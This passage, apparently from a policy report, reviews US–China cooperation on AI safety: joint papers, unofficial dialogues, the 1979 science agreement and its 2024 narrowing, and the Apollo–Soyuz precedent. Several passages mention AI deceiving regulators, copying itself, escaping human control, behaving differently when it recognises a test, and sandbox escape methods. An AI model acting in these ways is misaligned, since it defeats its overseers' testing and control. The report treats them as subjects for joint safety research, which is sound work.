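American and Chinese researchers co-wrote more than 46,000 AI papers in about a decade, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025), which used data from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. That figure covers all of AI, of which safety is a small part. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* counts 11,829 English-language safety papers with an American author between 2019 and 2024 and 6,772 with a Chinese author. The annual number grew by 66 per cent in the United States and 365 per cent in China over the period. Papers with authors from both countries count towards both totals.

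Bucknall and colleagues took their figures on joint safety papers from the observatory's co-authorship data, leaving out 2023 and 2024 because the data for those years were incomplete. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American safety researchers and has stayed ahead since, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. A paper with American, Chinese and British authors counts once for China and once for Britain.

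The results depend on what counts as safety research. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on bias in AI, found that only 13 of 389 papers with American authors (about 3 per cent) had Chinese co-authors, while 29 had British co-authors.

In all its counts, the Emerging Technology Observatory classifies authors by where they work, not their nationality, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as American. According to the documentation for its *Country Activity Tracker*, the sources miss many papers in Chinese, data for recent years are incomplete, and the software sometimes assigns authors to the wrong country. The counts of joint work are therefore approximate, and they don't measure how closely the authors worked together.

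Joint work on AI as a whole seems to be declining. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million publications and found that collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021 and that separate American and Chinese networks then began to form. Zhang put the peak of American–Chinese work in 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

That article also describes how quickly politics can disrupt scientific contact. On 23 March 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, published rules that appeared to exclude researchers from any institution under American sanctions. The organisers apologised and reversed the rules four days later, blaming poor communication with their lawyers. But the China Association for Science and Technology refused to count papers accepted at the 2026 conference when it assessed scientists' work. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University,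 said people now worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. The same caution would probably hinder joint safety research, even on subjects that neither government considers secret.

### Unofficial dialogues

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held talks on AI and security since October 2019. These are "Track II" talks, meaning that the participants do not represent their governments. The two institutions had completed 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a report from the Tsinghua centre (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In 2024 they also published a glossary with American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, which they updated in January 2026. The glossary could help officials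 notice when they are using the same word for different things.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are mainly for scientists. Since October 2023 Western and Chinese researchers have met at Ditchley Park in England, then in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes their 2023 statement, in which they called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. The scientists also wanted governments to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

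In Beijing in March 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed on "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval, helping to develop weapons and deceiving regulators. Participants recommended research on verification at the Venice meeting and discussed deception by AI in Shanghai in July 2025.

It is hard to find a government policy that clearly came from these meetings. The one-third target has evidently had little effect on research, since the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* describes safety as a small share of AI papers in both countries, though papers are only a rough guide to spending. In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student essay published by China Focus, Yaqi Li notes that there is no procedure for bringing the glossary's definitions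 into NIST's work, and argues that the Americans who attend the dialogues and those who brief Congress on AI largely belong to separate professional circles.

Chinese participants tend to be closer to their government. This gives them more influence at home, but Li points out that foreign partners may wonder whether a Chinese colleague is expressing a personal view or an official one. The same question arises with the China AI Safety and Development Association, the Chinese counterpart to the Western AI institutes, because it is a loose coalition that includes bodies with direct government ties. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its founding.

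Some of the experts' ideas have since appeared in official agreements. In an essay written before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Xiao Qian of the Tsinghua centre called for better communication about major AI incidents, and in September the two governments agreed to set up a channel. The dialogues may have helped, but governments had decades of experience with crisis lines and could have come up with the idea on their own.

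### Topics that both countries have written about

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground in what governments and companies had published. They collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and marked each passage about a risk of AI or a way of governing it, which gave them 430 quotations. Two researchers independently rated how far the two countries agreed on each subject, then discussed where their ratings differed.

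| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that people cannot explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; testing by simulated attack |
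| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing; legal liability; pilot projects |

The strong agreement is on fairly general aims, such as reliable AI, which almost any government would say it wants. Limits on computing, which a treaty on advanced AI might need, are among the areas of weakest agreement. Siddiqui and colleagues caution that the subjects on which two countries agree are not always the most valuable to discuss.

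The American evidence is also out of date. Executive branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American quotations, and Biden's order, since revoked, was a major source. The researchers expect American interest in technical standards and in limited talks with China to continue, but documents from the Trump administration might produce a different table.

Under these proposals, the American and Chinese governments would discuss tests for capabilities that threaten national security and ways to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing model weights. Standards bodies would handle the reliability of commercial products, and Chinese companies would join industry work on labelling AI-generated media. Unofficial dialogues would cover newer ideas, such as using AI to test other AI.

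The advice on national security tests seems to conflict with the matrix, which rates evaluations as a moderate risk to secrets. Both can be right if officials agree on which dangers to test for and which results should cause alarm, and each country then does its own testing.

### Proposals from 2026

The Tsinghua report appeared after the two presidents discussed an official AI dialogue in May. Xiao proposes joint discussions on safety testing and measures to build confidence over military AI and cyberattacks. Sun Chenghao, also at the centre, would ask other nuclear powers to promise human control over nuclear weapons. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. The two countries could instead go through the steps of a decision to use nuclear weapons and identify where AI would add danger. This would be valuable but very hard to do in any detail without exposing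 military secrets, and Sun accepts that transparency about nuclear forces is unlikely soon.

Sun also suggests pilot projects in climate monitoring, disaster management and early warning of disease. These are more joint development than risk cooperation, and they would let the two countries practice working together on less sensitive systems. In September, Sun called for regular discussions between officials and technical experts, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026).

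*Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (China Daily, 2026) reports similarly modest suggestions from American specialists at a Brookings event in October. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", in which the governments would start by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He preferred standards, principles and guidelines, the area that Bucknall and colleagues rate as least risky.

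Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment made the most technical proposal. He wants experts to compare ways of measuring whether a model might escape human control, and of testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test. They could also discuss how to build a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that can contain a capable model. Both countries have good reason to want better sandboxes, since the British institute's tests affected real organisations.

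Bucknall and colleagues think it is less risky to evaluate the systems that monitor and control AI than to evaluate the models themselves. A joint sandbox project could use an older public model and an environment built for the experiment, so neither side would have to reveal its own defences. The partners would still need to agree beforehand on what to do with any escape method they found, since it might also work against their own laboratories' sandboxes.

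Such a project would also need funding. Private organisations fund the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, but experiments with large models cost far more than meetings. American government laboratories face legal limits on research with China, so universities and independent institutes are more likely partners.

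## The US–China Science and Technology Agreement

The United States and China have had a general agreement on scientific cooperation since 1979, and their agencies have used it for joint work on subjects from birth defects to clean coal. It could have been a convenient framework for joint research on AI safety. But when the two governments renewed it in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and excluded AI.

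### How the agreement works

President Jimmy Carter and China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, signed the agreement in Washington on 31 January 1979, weeks after the two countries established diplomatic relations. The short text, reproduced in the USC U.S.-China Institute's *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange*, lists fields for cooperation, such as agriculture, energy, space and health, and methods, such as exchanges of scientists and joint research. It obliges neither government to carry out any particular project, and all activities depend on available funds.

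The work takes place under separate accords between agencies. The American Presidency Project's *Accord Implementing Cooperation in High Energy Physics* (1979) has the same date as the main agreement. By 2024 there were about 30 agency protocols and 40 sub-agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). A Joint Commission of officials from both countries plans the cooperation and is supposed to meet every year. The White House science office leads the American side, and the Ministry of Science and Technology the Chinese side.

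Under the 1979 text, the partners in each project decide how to divide the costs. A common arrangement is for each government to pay its own scientists, so no public money has to cross the border.

Drawing on American and German archives, *From Collaboration to Controversy* (DeMarco, 2024) found that Chinese officials wrote the first draft, basing it on their agreements with France and West Germany. They resisted American wording on intellectual property, which had no basis in Chinese law at the time. The Carter administration could be accommodating because it wanted a technologically stronger China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. In Grieco's formula, k was arguably below zero, since the United States counted some of China's gain as its own.

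Ownership of inventions became a more serious problem as Chinese science improved. The agreement called for partners to share rights fairly, but a Chinese regulation on technology imports gave ownership of any improvement to whoever made it. A Chinese partner could therefore claim its improvements to an American company's technology. The regulation also made the foreign supplier liable if the technology infringed someone else's rights. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), a post on a blog about Chinese intellectual property law, points out that the regulation outranked the agreement under Chinese law, so the science ministry could not resolve the conflict alone.

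In 2018 the two governments agreed on a new intellectual property annex. According to the excerpts in the U.S. Department of State's *Intellectual Property Amendment to U.S.-China Science and Technology Protocol* (2018), partners can settle the details of ownership in their own contracts, and neither country's rules on importing technology may prevent them from receiving their allocated rights. Each government may also copy and distribute publications from joint work without paying royalties. China revised its technology import regulation in March 2019, a year after the United States challenged it at the World Trade Organization.

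### The folic-acid study

In the best-known public health project, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Beijing Medical University tested whether folic acid, a cheap vitamin, could prevent neural tube defects. These serious malformations of the brain and spine, such as spina bifida, develop in the first month of pregnancy, often before a woman knows she is pregnant.

Between 1993 and 1995, Chinese health workers encouraged women who were about to marry to take a daily pill containing 400 micrograms of folic acid, starting before they conceived. Robert Berry and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1999. They had followed the pregnancies of 247,831 women, including 130,142 who had taken folic acid before or during pregnancy. The table gives the number of neural tube defects per 1,000 pregnancies.

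| Region | No folic acid | Folic acid around conception | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern China | 4.8 | 1.0 | About 80% |
| Southern China | 1.0 | 0.6 | About 40% |

The researchers did not assign women to the two groups at random, so women who chose to take the pills may also have eaten better or seen doctors more often. That could explain part of the difference but is unlikely to explain a fall of four-fifths, especially since randomised trials in Britain and Hungary had already found that larger doses, or folic acid combined with other vitamins, prevented these defects.

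Each country contributed something the other lacked. Neural tube defects were so common in northern China that researchers could measure the effect of a small dose of folic acid within a few years, and Chinese health workers could register and follow hundreds of thousands of women. The CDC had recommended 400 micrograms a day to American women in 1992, but nobody had tested that dose by itself on a similar scale.

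*The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, from the American think tank CSIS, credits this research with helping to prevent millions of birth defects. That seems generous, because the United States began requiring folic acid in flour in 1998, before the results came out, and China did not offer free pills to rural women nationwide until 2009. The study did give other countries good evidence for a cheap policy. It also caused little argument over ownership, because nobody could patent the vitamin and the researchers published their findings.

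### The Clean Energy Research Center

The Clean Energy Research Center was meant to produce technology that companies could sell, so ownership mattered much more. The two governments established it in November 2009. Its teams were spread across both countries and worked on clean coal, clean vehicles and energy-efficient buildings. The center's *CERC Annual Report* (2011) gives the budget as $150 million over five years, funded equally by the two countries.

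American agencies committed about $97 million to all clean energy cooperation with China between 2008 and 2015, according to *U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. The Center received $47.5 million of this, and private American partners roughly matched that amount. Each government paid its own researchers. American participants told GAO they gained access to leading Chinese engineers and experimental facilities that did not exist in the United States.

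Officials signed the Technology Management Plan, which set rules for inventions, in September 2011. *Intellectual Property*, from the Center's buildings programme (CERC-BEE), explains that the plan guaranteed rights in each country's territory and let partners negotiate the terms. The responsible ministries formally endorsed the plan so that partners could enforce it.

Few joint inventions seem to have followed. The Center's projects had led to 15 products by the end of 2015, including software that helps buildings save energy, but this total doesn't show how many inventions American and Chinese researchers made together. CERC-BEE's *CERC BEE Drafts Groundbreaking Joint IP Agreement* (2017) announced the Center's first joint intellectual property agreement, which came more than five years after the rules and covered an online tool for checking a building's energy use. The partners planned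 to make the tool open source, so they had little commercial value to divide.

Companies were cautious from the beginning. Daily Caller News Foundation's *DOE-Backed 'Clean Energy' Projects Hampered By Fears China Will Steal Tech* quotes GAO's finding that participating firms were reluctant to share "background IP", the technology they already owned before the project. GAO also reported that participants had no significant complaints about how the Energy Department managed these risks. The rules may have been adequate as written but failed to persuade companies to rely on them. A conference paper, *Gains from Collaborative R&D*, reached a similar preliminary conclusion, finding that many projects successfully combined work from both countries but that the Center produced less than expected, partly because the two legal systems were hard to reconcile.

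Some American firms, however, said the Center helped China overtake them in electric vehicles. The timing fits, but the Center was probably too small to have had much effect. Scott Kennedy of CSIS has estimated Chinese government support for electric vehicles at about $231 billion between 2009 and 2023, more than a thousand times the Center's original budget.

### Lapses and the 2024 renewal

The governments have normally renewed the agreement every five years, but since 2017 they have often missed the deadline. *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) puts the most recent lapse in August 2023, while the Congressional Research Service puts it a year later. The official texts support the later date.

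| Term ended | Next text signed | New term |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2017 | 30–31 January 2018 | Six months, counted from 27 October 2017 |
| 27 August 2023 | 31 August 2023 | Six months |
| February 2024 | February 2024 | Six months, to 27 August 2024 |
| 27 August 2024 | 13 December 2024 | Five years, counted from 27 August 2024 |

A library record of the first short extension, *Scientific and technical cooperation* (2023), shows that officials signed it in Beijing on 31 August 2023 and that it took effect at once. Any gap that year therefore lasted at most four days. In 2024 there was a gap of 108 days, which the governments closed retroactively. China's science ministry counted the new term from 27 August, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024).

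A lapse does not necessarily stop every project, because under the 1979 text, agreements between agencies can outlast the main one. Some expire on the same date as the main agreement, however, so the protocol that closed the 2017 gap, the U.S. Department of State's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2018), had to extend those as well.

The renewal was contentious because many in Congress wanted to let the agreement die. In June 2023 ten Republican members of the House of Representatives, led by Mike Gallagher, asked the State Department not to extend it. The department chose to renegotiate it, and the protocol of 13 December 2024 made several changes:

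- It covers only work between the two governments. The old text also encouraged cooperation between universities and other bodies.
- It is limited to basic research and excludes work to develop "critical and emerging technologies".
- It adds provisions on the safety of researchers and the settlement of disputes.
- A new annex deals with transparency and equal access to data.

The South China Morning Post reported that American agencies must also review proposed projects more closely among themselves. The American side wanted the narrower scope, which may matter more in China than in the United States. CSIS notes that Washington had always seen the agreement as governing its own work, while Beijing treated it as support for scientific cooperation in general. A Chinese university that wants an American partner may now find it harder to show government approval.

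### Pressure since the renewal

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, condemned the protocol on the day it was signed. The committee's *Letter to Secretary Blinken Condemning STA Extension* (2024) called a late renewal "a clear attempt to tie the hands of the incoming administration". Trump's officials have not acted as if they had to end the agreement. The State Department published the new text in April 2025, and a year later a House committee was still treating the agreement as a working framework. Trump's first administration had renewed the agreement in 2018.

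Congress has focused on oversight. In September 2024 the House passed a bill that would require the State Department to give at least 15 days' notice, including the full text, before any renewal, according to Ripon Advance's *House passes Barr’s bill to increase oversight of science, tech agreements* (2024). The bill had not become law when the department signed the protocol three months later.

On 23 April 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked the State Department whether it had any central system for tracking the agencies' sub-agreements with China. In its letter, the committee maintained that no such system existed and that agencies did not have to report what they signed. A 2002 law had directed the State Department to track the protocols and required a report every two years on how the agreement benefited China's economy and military. Congress bears some responsibility for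 the lack of oversight because it repealed the reporting requirement in 2016.

Other proposals would cut off funding for joint research without changing the agreement itself. The Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act, which several members of Congress introduced in May 2026, would bar researchers from using federal funds to work with blacklisted Chinese institutions or individuals. *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026), published in the Chinese science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, reports that the ban would also cover joint papers and the shared supervision of students.

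A rule that the White House budget office proposed the same month could go further. It would in effect extend to all federally funded scientists a ban that has applied to NASA's dealings with China since 2011, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026). The rule would also give political appointees more power over research grants. Song's *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (2026) reports that the public sent in nearly 500,000 comments. The Post examined 50,000 of them and found about 88 per cent negative.

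In September, Congress barred the budget office from completing the rule before 11 December 2026. AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal by an association of biologists, warns that some agencies are already writing parts of the rule into their own policies. If the rule takes effect, most American universities could lose the federal money they would need for work with China, even while the agreement remains in force.

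### Data and the people who collect it

The 1979 text required each government to use its best efforts to give the other's scientists access to places, institutions and data. China has not always done so. The Congressional Research Service reports that China withheld influenza strains needed for American vaccines, and that in 2019 it cut off access to US-funded coronavirus work in Wuhan. These cases are serious because supporters cite disease surveillance as one of the agreement's main benefits.

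Chinese law has since made sharing data harder even for willing scientists. The Data Security Law of 2021 restricts the export of "important data", a category that officials can interpret broadly. In 2024 regulators exempted data gathered in academic cooperation if it contained no important data or personal information. A new folic-acid study would probably not qualify, because it would need the medical records of individual women.

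American restrictions have grown too. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, barred institutions in China from its protected databases. The agreement's new data annex gives agencies a way to exchange government data but does not require them to use it.

Scientists also worry about their own safety in China, where the authorities sometimes impose exit bans, orders that stop a person from leaving the country. Under the new protocol, neither government "should" arbitrarily detain researchers or subject them to such bans. Because "should" is usually non-binding, this promise may be weaker than it looks. CSIS also presents the duty to help researchers enter and leave promptly as a response to recent fears, but the 1979 text contains nearly the same sentence, which evidently did not solve the problem.

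Far more scientists have travelled from China to the United States than the other way. In 2023 there were about 124,000 Chinese graduate students in the United States and only 469 American students of any kind in China. Critics see these figures as proof that China learns more from the relationship. But American laboratories also rely on those graduate students for much of their research, and because so few Americans study in China, few people in the United States know Chinese laboratories well.

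### Theft, military use and prosecutions

Critics most often cite a 2017 finding by US patent office officials, who identified more than 400 Chinese patents tied to projects under the agreement. Chinese companies had commercialised the inventions without any commercial benefit to the United States. The Oversight Committee's letter repeats the figure but takes it from the Congressional Research Service, so the two are not independent evidence. The figure does not show how many of the patents involved theft, since some of the inventions may have belonged to the Chinese partners under the terms of the project.

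The agreement would be easier to judge if the governments told each other which patents came out of joint work. The 2024 protocol does not require this, which the blog China IPR criticises. The Chinese text also uses a term for lower-level rules where the English has "regulations", and the blog warns that a Chinese ministry could use that wording to bring back the old rules on ownership.

Military use is a harder problem because the same research can serve civilian and military purposes. Gallagher and the other lawmakers wrote in their 2023 letter that China was "seeking to leverage civilian and commercial research for military and defense purposes" (WTTL, *Hill Says Don't Renew US-China Tech Deal*). One of their examples, according to Malay Mail (2023), was joint work with China's weather agency. That work involved balloons carrying instruments, and the letter came a few months after the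 balloon incident of February 2023. The comparison with that incident is suggestive but weak, since weather services everywhere have used such balloons for decades.

DeMarco argues that the agreement has never been the source of this danger. Export controls have always determined which sensitive technologies Americans may share, and those controls have loosened and tightened over the years while the agreement has barely changed. That is a good reason to regulate the technology directly, but it does not fully answer the critics, because scientists can pass on useful methods and experience in conversations that no export licence covers.

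American attempts to stop theft have also discouraged legitimate research. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that also prosecuted academics, often for failing to disclose Chinese funding or jobs. Prosecutors dropped several of these cases, including one against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. CSIS reports that joint American–Chinese publications have declined since 2018, and cites research that found a broad loss of scientific productivity in fields unrelated to national security. The pandemic accounts for some of the decline in contact.

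Visa policy has been similarly discouraging. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to many graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. In May 2025 the State Department threatened to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, though Trump later said hundreds of thousands of them would be welcome. A student deciding where to spend five years on a doctorate may give more weight to the threat.

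### What counts as a benefit

Many of these disputes are hard to resolve because the two governments never agreed how to measure results. GAO's audit shows that even American programmes used different measures. The Clean Energy Research Center counted 15 products, a trade agency's programme claimed about $230 million in exports by 2015, and a State Department programme on climate change reported training 48 people. The three programmes generally had not set targets, so auditors could not tell whether these results were good.

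The Energy Department explained that the Center was new in 2011, which was a fair excuse at first but less convincing after five years. Targets would not have settled the argument about China's gains, because American agencies mainly recorded what the American side received. To answer the critics, they would have needed comparable figures for Chinese products, patents and sales.

Supporters and opponents of the agreement tend to judge it by different measures. The folic-acid study looks excellent for public health but produced no patents. Counting patents makes China appear to have gained more, but leaves out the medical knowledge that both countries used.

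### Renewing or ending the agreement

Supporters of the agreement argue that the United States has more to learn from China than it did in 1979. As early as 1987, the White House science office concluded that American agencies had underestimated the scientific benefits of working with China. Chinese researchers have since become peers in many fields, and cooperation lets American officials see more of China's research. CSIS and DeMarco also argue that scientific contact helps the two governments understand each other when relations are bad.

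There is also a practical case for the agreement, because it sets terms for intellectual property, publication and data that American agencies would otherwise have to negotiate separately. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Applauds the Extension of the Science and Technology Agreement* (2024) praised the agreement's "robust intellectual property protection". China IPR is more critical because the new version does not protect private companies. It calls the agreement "a narrow and weak bridge", but still better than nothing.

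Opponents reply that China is an unreliable partner that takes more than it gives. They expect it to exclude Americans from its best laboratories once it no longer needs them, as it has done in some industries. They therefore place little trust in a written promise of reciprocity, and argue that renewing the agreement without penalties for past breaches teaches China that it can break the terms without consequence. They also object to giving a rival any help in fields that China's industrial plans target for growth.

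The case for keeping the agreement seems stronger, mainly because it obliges neither country to start a project and American officials can refuse any they consider dangerous. Ending it would also remove some protections for American researchers without stopping Chinese scientists from reading American papers or working with Europeans. But the opponents are right about oversight. The US government cannot list its own sub-agreements, so it is in a poor position to say that they serve its interests.

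### What remains possible on AI

The phrase "critical and emerging technologies" includes technologies related to AI and quantum computing, according to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*, an Associated Press story. The White House's official list of such technologies, published in February 2024, includes AI, as well as techniques for assessing AI systems and making them safer. If officials use that list to apply the exclusion, it rules out much of the research on AI safety along with research on AI capabilities.

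Agencies could still use AI as a tool in permitted subjects. Their existing sub-agreements cover fields including health, agriculture and the atmosphere. American and Chinese scientists could, for example, exchange influenza data under the agreement, and each team could analyse it with its own models. A jointly trained weather model would be more doubtful, because the partners would be developing AI as well as studying the weather. The American agencies that review each project would have to decide whether to allow it, and they would have little incentive to approve a borderline case.

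Some work on AI risk does not involve developing technology. Agreeing on a definition of an AI incident, for instance, requires officials and lawyers more than engineers. The two governments do not need the science agreement for such work, since the AI dialogue they announced in September 2026 is a more natural place for it. They could also sign a separate protocol on AI safety research, because the exclusion applies only to this agreement.

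The agreement no longer covers universities and companies, so the exclusion does not apply to them either. They can continue joint research if export controls and their funders allow it. For American academics, the most important limit may soon be the proposed rule on federal grants. A privately funded project on an older public model would avoid that limit, but it would still need Chinese permission to export any sensitive data.

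The two earlier projects suggest that AI research would be easiest to share when nobody needs to own the results. Like the folic-acid results, methods for detecting whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test would be useful to both countries without anyone needing to own them. Each government could pay its own scientists and publish the findings. A project to build a safer commercial model would be more like the Clean Energy Research Center, with companies reluctant to share their best technology. The agreement's current term ends in August 2029, when the governments will have to decide again whether to exclude AI.

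## American–Russian projects in space

American and Soviet crews docked two spacecraft in orbit in July 1975, and Americans and Russians have lived together on the International Space Station since November 2000. These are among the most ambitious projects rivals have attempted together. They were also sensitive, because space rockets and missiles share much of their engineering.

### From weather data to a joint flight

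Early cooperation was modest and mostly disappointing. In December 1962 NASA and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to coordinate work on weather satellites, communications and the Earth's magnetic field. They opened a direct link for weather data between Washington and Moscow, but the Soviet data arrived late and were of poor quality. Soviet secrecy and limited data-processing equipment were partly responsible, according to *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985).

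In May 1970 Moscow accepted an American proposal for a common docking mechanism, which would let either country rescue the other's crews. *The Partnership*, NASA's official history of the project (Ezell and Ezell, 1978), recounts that American diplomats, defence officials and intelligence officers wrongly warned NASA's first delegation that the Soviets would talk at length and then refuse to cooperate. Moscow may have wanted technical help, since Soviet spacecraft had repeatedly had trouble docking, or a symbol of better relations.

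In January 1971 the two sides agreed on a wider programme. Soviet officials preferred general wording, but NASA insisted on specific tasks because of its experience in 1962. Five working groups of American and Soviet specialists took charge of weather satellites, weather rockets, the natural environment, the Moon and planets, and space medicine. Other groups handled the docking project.

President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, signed a five-year space agreement in Moscow on 24 May 1972, at the summit that also produced the Incidents at Sea agreement. It included a plan to dock an Apollo spacecraft with a Soyuz in 1975. The Soviet draft had reached Washington only four days earlier, and George Low of NASA worked on it with the State Department until the middle of the night. Ezell and Ezell report that Low cut one major passage, on communications satellites, because American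 companies ran that business and NASA had no authority to negotiate for them. A government that wanted to share AI models would have the same difficulty.

The engineers had unusual freedom because the White House wanted the project. Astronomy's *50 years since the 'Handshake in Space'* reports that in 1971 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told NASA officials, "As long as you stick to space, do anything you want to do". Ezell and Ezell also stress the fixed launch date, which made it hard for either government to stall, and contrast it with the open-ended talks on limiting nuclear arms. The contrast is a little unfair, since the first arms limits were ready for signature two days after the space agreement, although talks on a second treaty did continue until 1979.

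### A docking ring with no subordinate half

In earlier docking systems, one spacecraft pushed a probe into a socket on the other, so each craft had a fixed role. The new system was "androgynous", meaning that both craft carried the same kind of ring and either could be the active one. The active craft extended its ring, whose guides meshed with those on the other craft until latches caught. Shock absorbers took up the impact, a winch pulled the ring back, and stronger hooks locked the two ships together.

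The androgynous docking design suited a rescue system because any craft could dock with any other. It also meant that neither country had to accept the passive role. Apollo was the active craft in the first docking, and Soyuz was the active craft in the second, two days later. Jenks (2021), in *Androgynous Coupling and the Engineering of Peace*, describes the design as an attempt at a technological fix for the rivalry between the two countries.

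The docking design was a compromise. In November 1971 a NASA team led by Caldwell Johnson proposed four guides and eight hydraulic shock absorbers. Vladimir Syromyatnikov, the chief Soviet docking engineer, wanted three guides and six electromechanical shock absorbers. A hydraulic absorber was most likely to fail by leaking, so it was safer to have several, while an electromechanical pair was most likely to jam, so it was safer to have few. Ezell and Ezell report that the teams started from the Soviet design because the Soviets had already invested heavily in theirs and the Americans had not. The teams then accepted that they would not agree on the shock absorbers.

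| Part | What the two sides fixed together | What each side kept or chose |
|---|---|---|
| Docking ring | Number, shape and size of the guides; American capture latches and Soviet structural hooks | Each country built its own |
| Shock absorbers | That they must absorb the docking forces | Hydraulic on the American ring, electromechanical on the Soviet one |
| Cabin air | Soyuz would lower its pressure by about a third while docked | Pure oxygen in Apollo; nitrogen and oxygen in Soyuz |
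| Radio | Soyuz would carry equipment for an American frequency and for measuring distance | The rest of each communications system |

By April 1972, American and Soviet engineers had put the dimensions of the docking system on four sheets of drawings. Both teams could work from the drawings, which later needed only minor refinement. Each country then built its own hardware to a single set of interface specifications, according to NASA's *Apollo Soyuz Test Project*. The teams tested their docking rings against each other in Houston for 14 weeks in 1973 and again in the summer of 1974. They could therefore confirm that the connection worked without inspecting most of the hardware behind it.

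The limits on disclosure were harder to keep when something went wrong. In August 1974 the Soviet spacecraft Soyuz 15 failed to dock with a space station. The Americans were worried because their own crew would soon depend on a Soyuz. Vladimir Shatalov, the general in charge of cosmonaut training, briefed the American commander and then told reporters that the flight had tested an automatic docking system, according to Ezell and Ezell. He did not tell them that the station was military.

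### Costs and technology transfer

The flight cost NASA $214.2 million, plus a spacecraft and rocket worth $100 million left over from the Moon programme. The Soviet Union did not publish its budget. Critics called the project a "costly space circus" and argued that the money should have paid for research, such as another mission like Skylab, the first American space station. NASA had already rejected a second Skylab as too expensive. The joint flight kept NASA's teams working during the long wait for the Space Shuttle.

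Critics also feared that the project would hand American technology to the Soviet space programme. Chris Kraft, who ran NASA's centre in Houston, and several colleagues thought this unlikely because Apollo's equipment was already out of date. NASA lent the Soviets a radio transceiver, for example, but found no evidence that they had taken it apart, and they could not have manufactured the components anyway. Ezell and Ezell report that Kraft thought the most useful thing the Soviets could have learned was how NASA managed large projects, but doubted they could apply it. He believed NASA had learned things about the Soviet programme that it would probably not have discovered otherwise.

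Kraft and his colleagues were defending their own work, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted in 1985 that nobody had specifically studied technology transfer in space cooperation. But it gave a reason why the United States might gain more than the Soviet Union. NASA published so much that the Soviets could learn a great deal without cooperating, while official exchanges supplied about 90 per cent of the scientific and technical information that Americans received from the Soviet Union. In 1982 the State Department listed the space agreement among four from which the United States benefited more. The side with the more advanced technology therefore does not always learn less, which matters when assessing relative gains.

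A project's size was also a poor guide to its risk. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that joint analysis of data could give away more than a large mission carefully designed to protect secrets.

### Why cooperation faded after 1975

The governments renewed the agreement for five years in 1977 and set up working groups to plan a meeting between the Shuttle and a Soviet Salyut space station. The two craft complemented each other, since a Salyut could stay in orbit for a long time and the Shuttle could carry people and heavy supplies. But relations had been worsening since the Soviet Union and Cuba intervened in Angola. By 1978 the White House doubted that it wanted another spectacular joint mission, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 made one politically impossible. Washington let the agreement expire in 1982 as part of its sanctions over martial law in Poland.

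A few projects survived, including a 1983 Soviet satellite flight that carried monkeys and four American medical instruments. Otherwise the working groups dissolved, and Soviet officials maintained that even contact between individual scientists needed a government agreement. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that cooperation was easier to end than to restart. The two governments signed a new agreement in April 1987 (*Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, 1987).

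*The Partnership* and *Soviet/Russian-American space cooperation*, a later thesis, both connect the decline to the end of détente. There was also a practical reason. Apollo never flew again after 1975, the Shuttle did not reach orbit until 1981, and each country could run its own programme without the other, so neither lost much by ending the cooperation.

### The International Space Station

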